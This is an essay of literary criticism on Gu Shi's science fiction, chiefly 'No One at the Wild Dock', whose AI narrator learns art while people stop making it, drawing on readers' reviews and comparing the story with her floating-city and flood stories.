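Han Song's "Reunion", another story in the anthology, shows this technology in public use. A security officer at a future Beijing West railway station chases a passenger whom the station's screens have marked as "intentionally lost", and the officer ends up in the interrogation room. Travellers can't opt out of the screens, and the authorities act on what they show. McGeary points out that face recognition is already changing law enforcement in China, but Gu Shi gives the technology to ordinary people, who use it on their friends.

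### An AI that begins as a slow pupil

"No One at the Wild Dock" first appeared in Chinese in 2020. S. Qiouyi Lu's English translation came out in January 2022 in *Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine. Gu Shi tells the story from the point of view of an AI called Ai. It opens with the sentence "Humanity will die" and then goes back to Ai's education.

Ai's first task is to understand speech, and he is bad at it. In a Goodreads review of *Clarkesworld Magazine, Issue 184, January 2022*, Oleksandr Zholud quotes an early lesson. A woman slams down a ruler and complains to a man that Ai has turned out to be an idiot after all the effort of getting him to hear human speech. Ai, holding back tears, repeats that "he's an idiot".

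Ai repeats the remark accurately and may have grasped its grammar, but he hasn't worked out whom the words refer to. A child who understood that the remark was about him would say "I'm an idiot" or, more likely, protest.

Naik (2023), in *"No One at the Wild Dock" by Gu Shi*, describes how Ai then slowly acquires knowledge and skills, including art, and eventually sentience. Sentience normally means the capacity to feel, so the order is odd, since Ai is close to tears in a lesson where he can still only copy. He probably gains self-awareness late, or an understanding of what he feels. If so, the instructors with the ruler were hurting a pupil who could suffer well before he could say so. Naik admires the depth of emotion and the subtle changes in how Ai deals with people as he develops.

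Readers disagree about whether this is a believable account of AI. Tomislav, another Goodreads reviewer, gave the story one star out of five in November 2023, saying that it rested on an oversimplified idea of how AI works and might have succeeded in the 1950s. His criticism is fair when applied to the schoolroom, because engineers train a language model on an enormous amount of text, with no instructor beside it, before anyone corrects its answers. But the story's broad sequence of imitation first and correction by people later is closer to real practice than he allows.

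In March 2023, eight months before Tomislav's review, a reader called Nicole had almost the opposite complaint. She found the story well crafted but couldn't say she liked it, because it was too close to the trouble that AI art and text generators were causing at the time. The two views are compatible, since Tomislav was judging how Ai learns, while Nicole was thinking about what happens to everyone else once he has learned it. Gu Shi published the story about two years before image generators became widely available, so its portrayal of the effects on other people has aged much better than its portrayal of how Ai learns.

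### Giving up art

Naik praises the story's commentary on people's dependence on technology, which Gu Shi combines with the rapid growth of Ai's abilities. Thia, a Goodreads reader, gives the most detailed account of the plot, describing a world where people stop making art because Ai does it better. Thia finds this unrealistic, since artists don't normally stop because another artist is better.

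The objection is good. Millions of people still play chess, although computers have beaten the world's best players for decades, and most people who sing in choirs know that better recordings exist. People do these things partly because they enjoy them.

Paid work is different, though. A young illustrator usually gets good by doing dull jobs for money, such as menus, leaflets and the covers of cheap books. If an AI does those jobs, she can still draw in her spare time, but she will get much less practice, and in thirty years few people may be able to teach drawing to a high standard. Each customer simply buys the better or cheaper picture, and nobody forbids her to draw or makes anyone use the AI. A gradual loss like this is more plausible than all of humanity giving up art at once, and it might still have the same result.

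At first, the instructors control Ai and treat him badly. None of the reviews describes him seizing power later, and by Thia's account he wouldn't need to. Each person can refuse to depend on him, but one painter's refusal does little to preserve painting as a profession.

### The last human

According to Thia, the story ends with Ai realising that he is the last human, because people have become like robots and no longer appreciate the nature around them. This gives the opening sentence a second meaning. If "humanity" means a way of paying attention to the world, a machine can learn it and people can lose it, so humanity can die without anyone being killed.

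The ending works better as a reproach than as a literal definition of a human being. People taught Ai to appreciate art, presumably because they thought it was worth appreciating, and then stopped appreciating it themselves. Taken literally, the definition would be alarming, because a man who never looks at a tree can still love his children and feel pain, and anyone who decided that he had stopped being human might mistreat him.

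The title comes from "Xijian, Chuzhou", a short poem by the eighth-century poet Wei Yingwu. A Goodreads reader called Snail quotes the version in the English text. Grass grows beside a river, orioles call from deep in the trees, and the spring tide brings rain in the evening. In the last line "a ferry drifts empty, carrying no one in the wild". The ferry is usable, but nobody has come to the crossing. The image suits a world full of capable machines whose users have lost interest in going anywhere. The poem also depends on someone noticing the grass and the orioles, and by the end of the story Ai may be the only one who would.

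"Wild Dock" has little to do with cities. Its central image is an empty riverbank, and the reviewers mention no city. Its only link to Gu Shi's urban fiction is the theme of dependence. In "City of Choice", dependence makes the evacuation system almost impossible to switch off. In "Wild Dock", switching Ai off would not bring back the skills people have lost, because they would have to want to learn them again.

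### A city that rises with the water

Like "City of Choice", "Mothership Comes to the Heart of the Ocean" came out in English in 2023, in Ken Liu's translation. Brookins calls it a "mildly utopian" vision of a flexible floating city, and considers Gu Shi's two stories the closest in the anthology to traditional "big idea" science fiction. The reviewers who discuss the evacuation software in "City of Choice" mention nothing similar in "Mothership". Either computers or a competent harbour crew could do much of the work of watching the weather, moorings and pumps in a town on linked platforms, so it would be a mistake to treat the story as a statement about AI.

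It is more useful as a comparison for Ze City. According to Strange Horizons, each of the print anthology's four parts opens with a long novelette and closes with a short story by the same writer, with essays and discussions in between. Gu Shi's part therefore begins in a city that floods and ends in a floating city. The floating city better suits the anthology's hopeful purpose, which Ezeiyoke thinks echoes *Capitalist Realism*, Mark Fisher's book about how hard people find it to imagine an alternative to the present economic system.

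The optimism has a sound engineering basis. The Da Yu system has power over people because dry roads are scarce. A floating platform rises with the water, so its streets stay dry in an ordinary flood and nobody has to ration them. Gu Shi's more hopeful city would avoid the worst decision in "City of Choice" without needing a fairer algorithm, because it would remove the shortage that makes that decision necessary.

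Other shortages could take its place. Platforms have a limited number of homes, and fresh water and shelter from a typhoon could run short at sea. Somebody must also have decided who moved from the land first and who paid for it. The people who moved lost the land under their old town and whatever they couldn't carry.

A young girl is unlikely to know much about any of this, and Gu Shi's choice of viewpoint probably explains some of the story's cheerfulness. A child in a floating city didn't choose to live there and can't move out, and she may never ask who runs it as long as it works. One of the girls Tushan Jiao rescues could also have told "City of Choice" as a fairly hopeful story about a brave woman who came through the water to fetch her, if she ended it before her new mother found out why nobody had come for the rest of the family.
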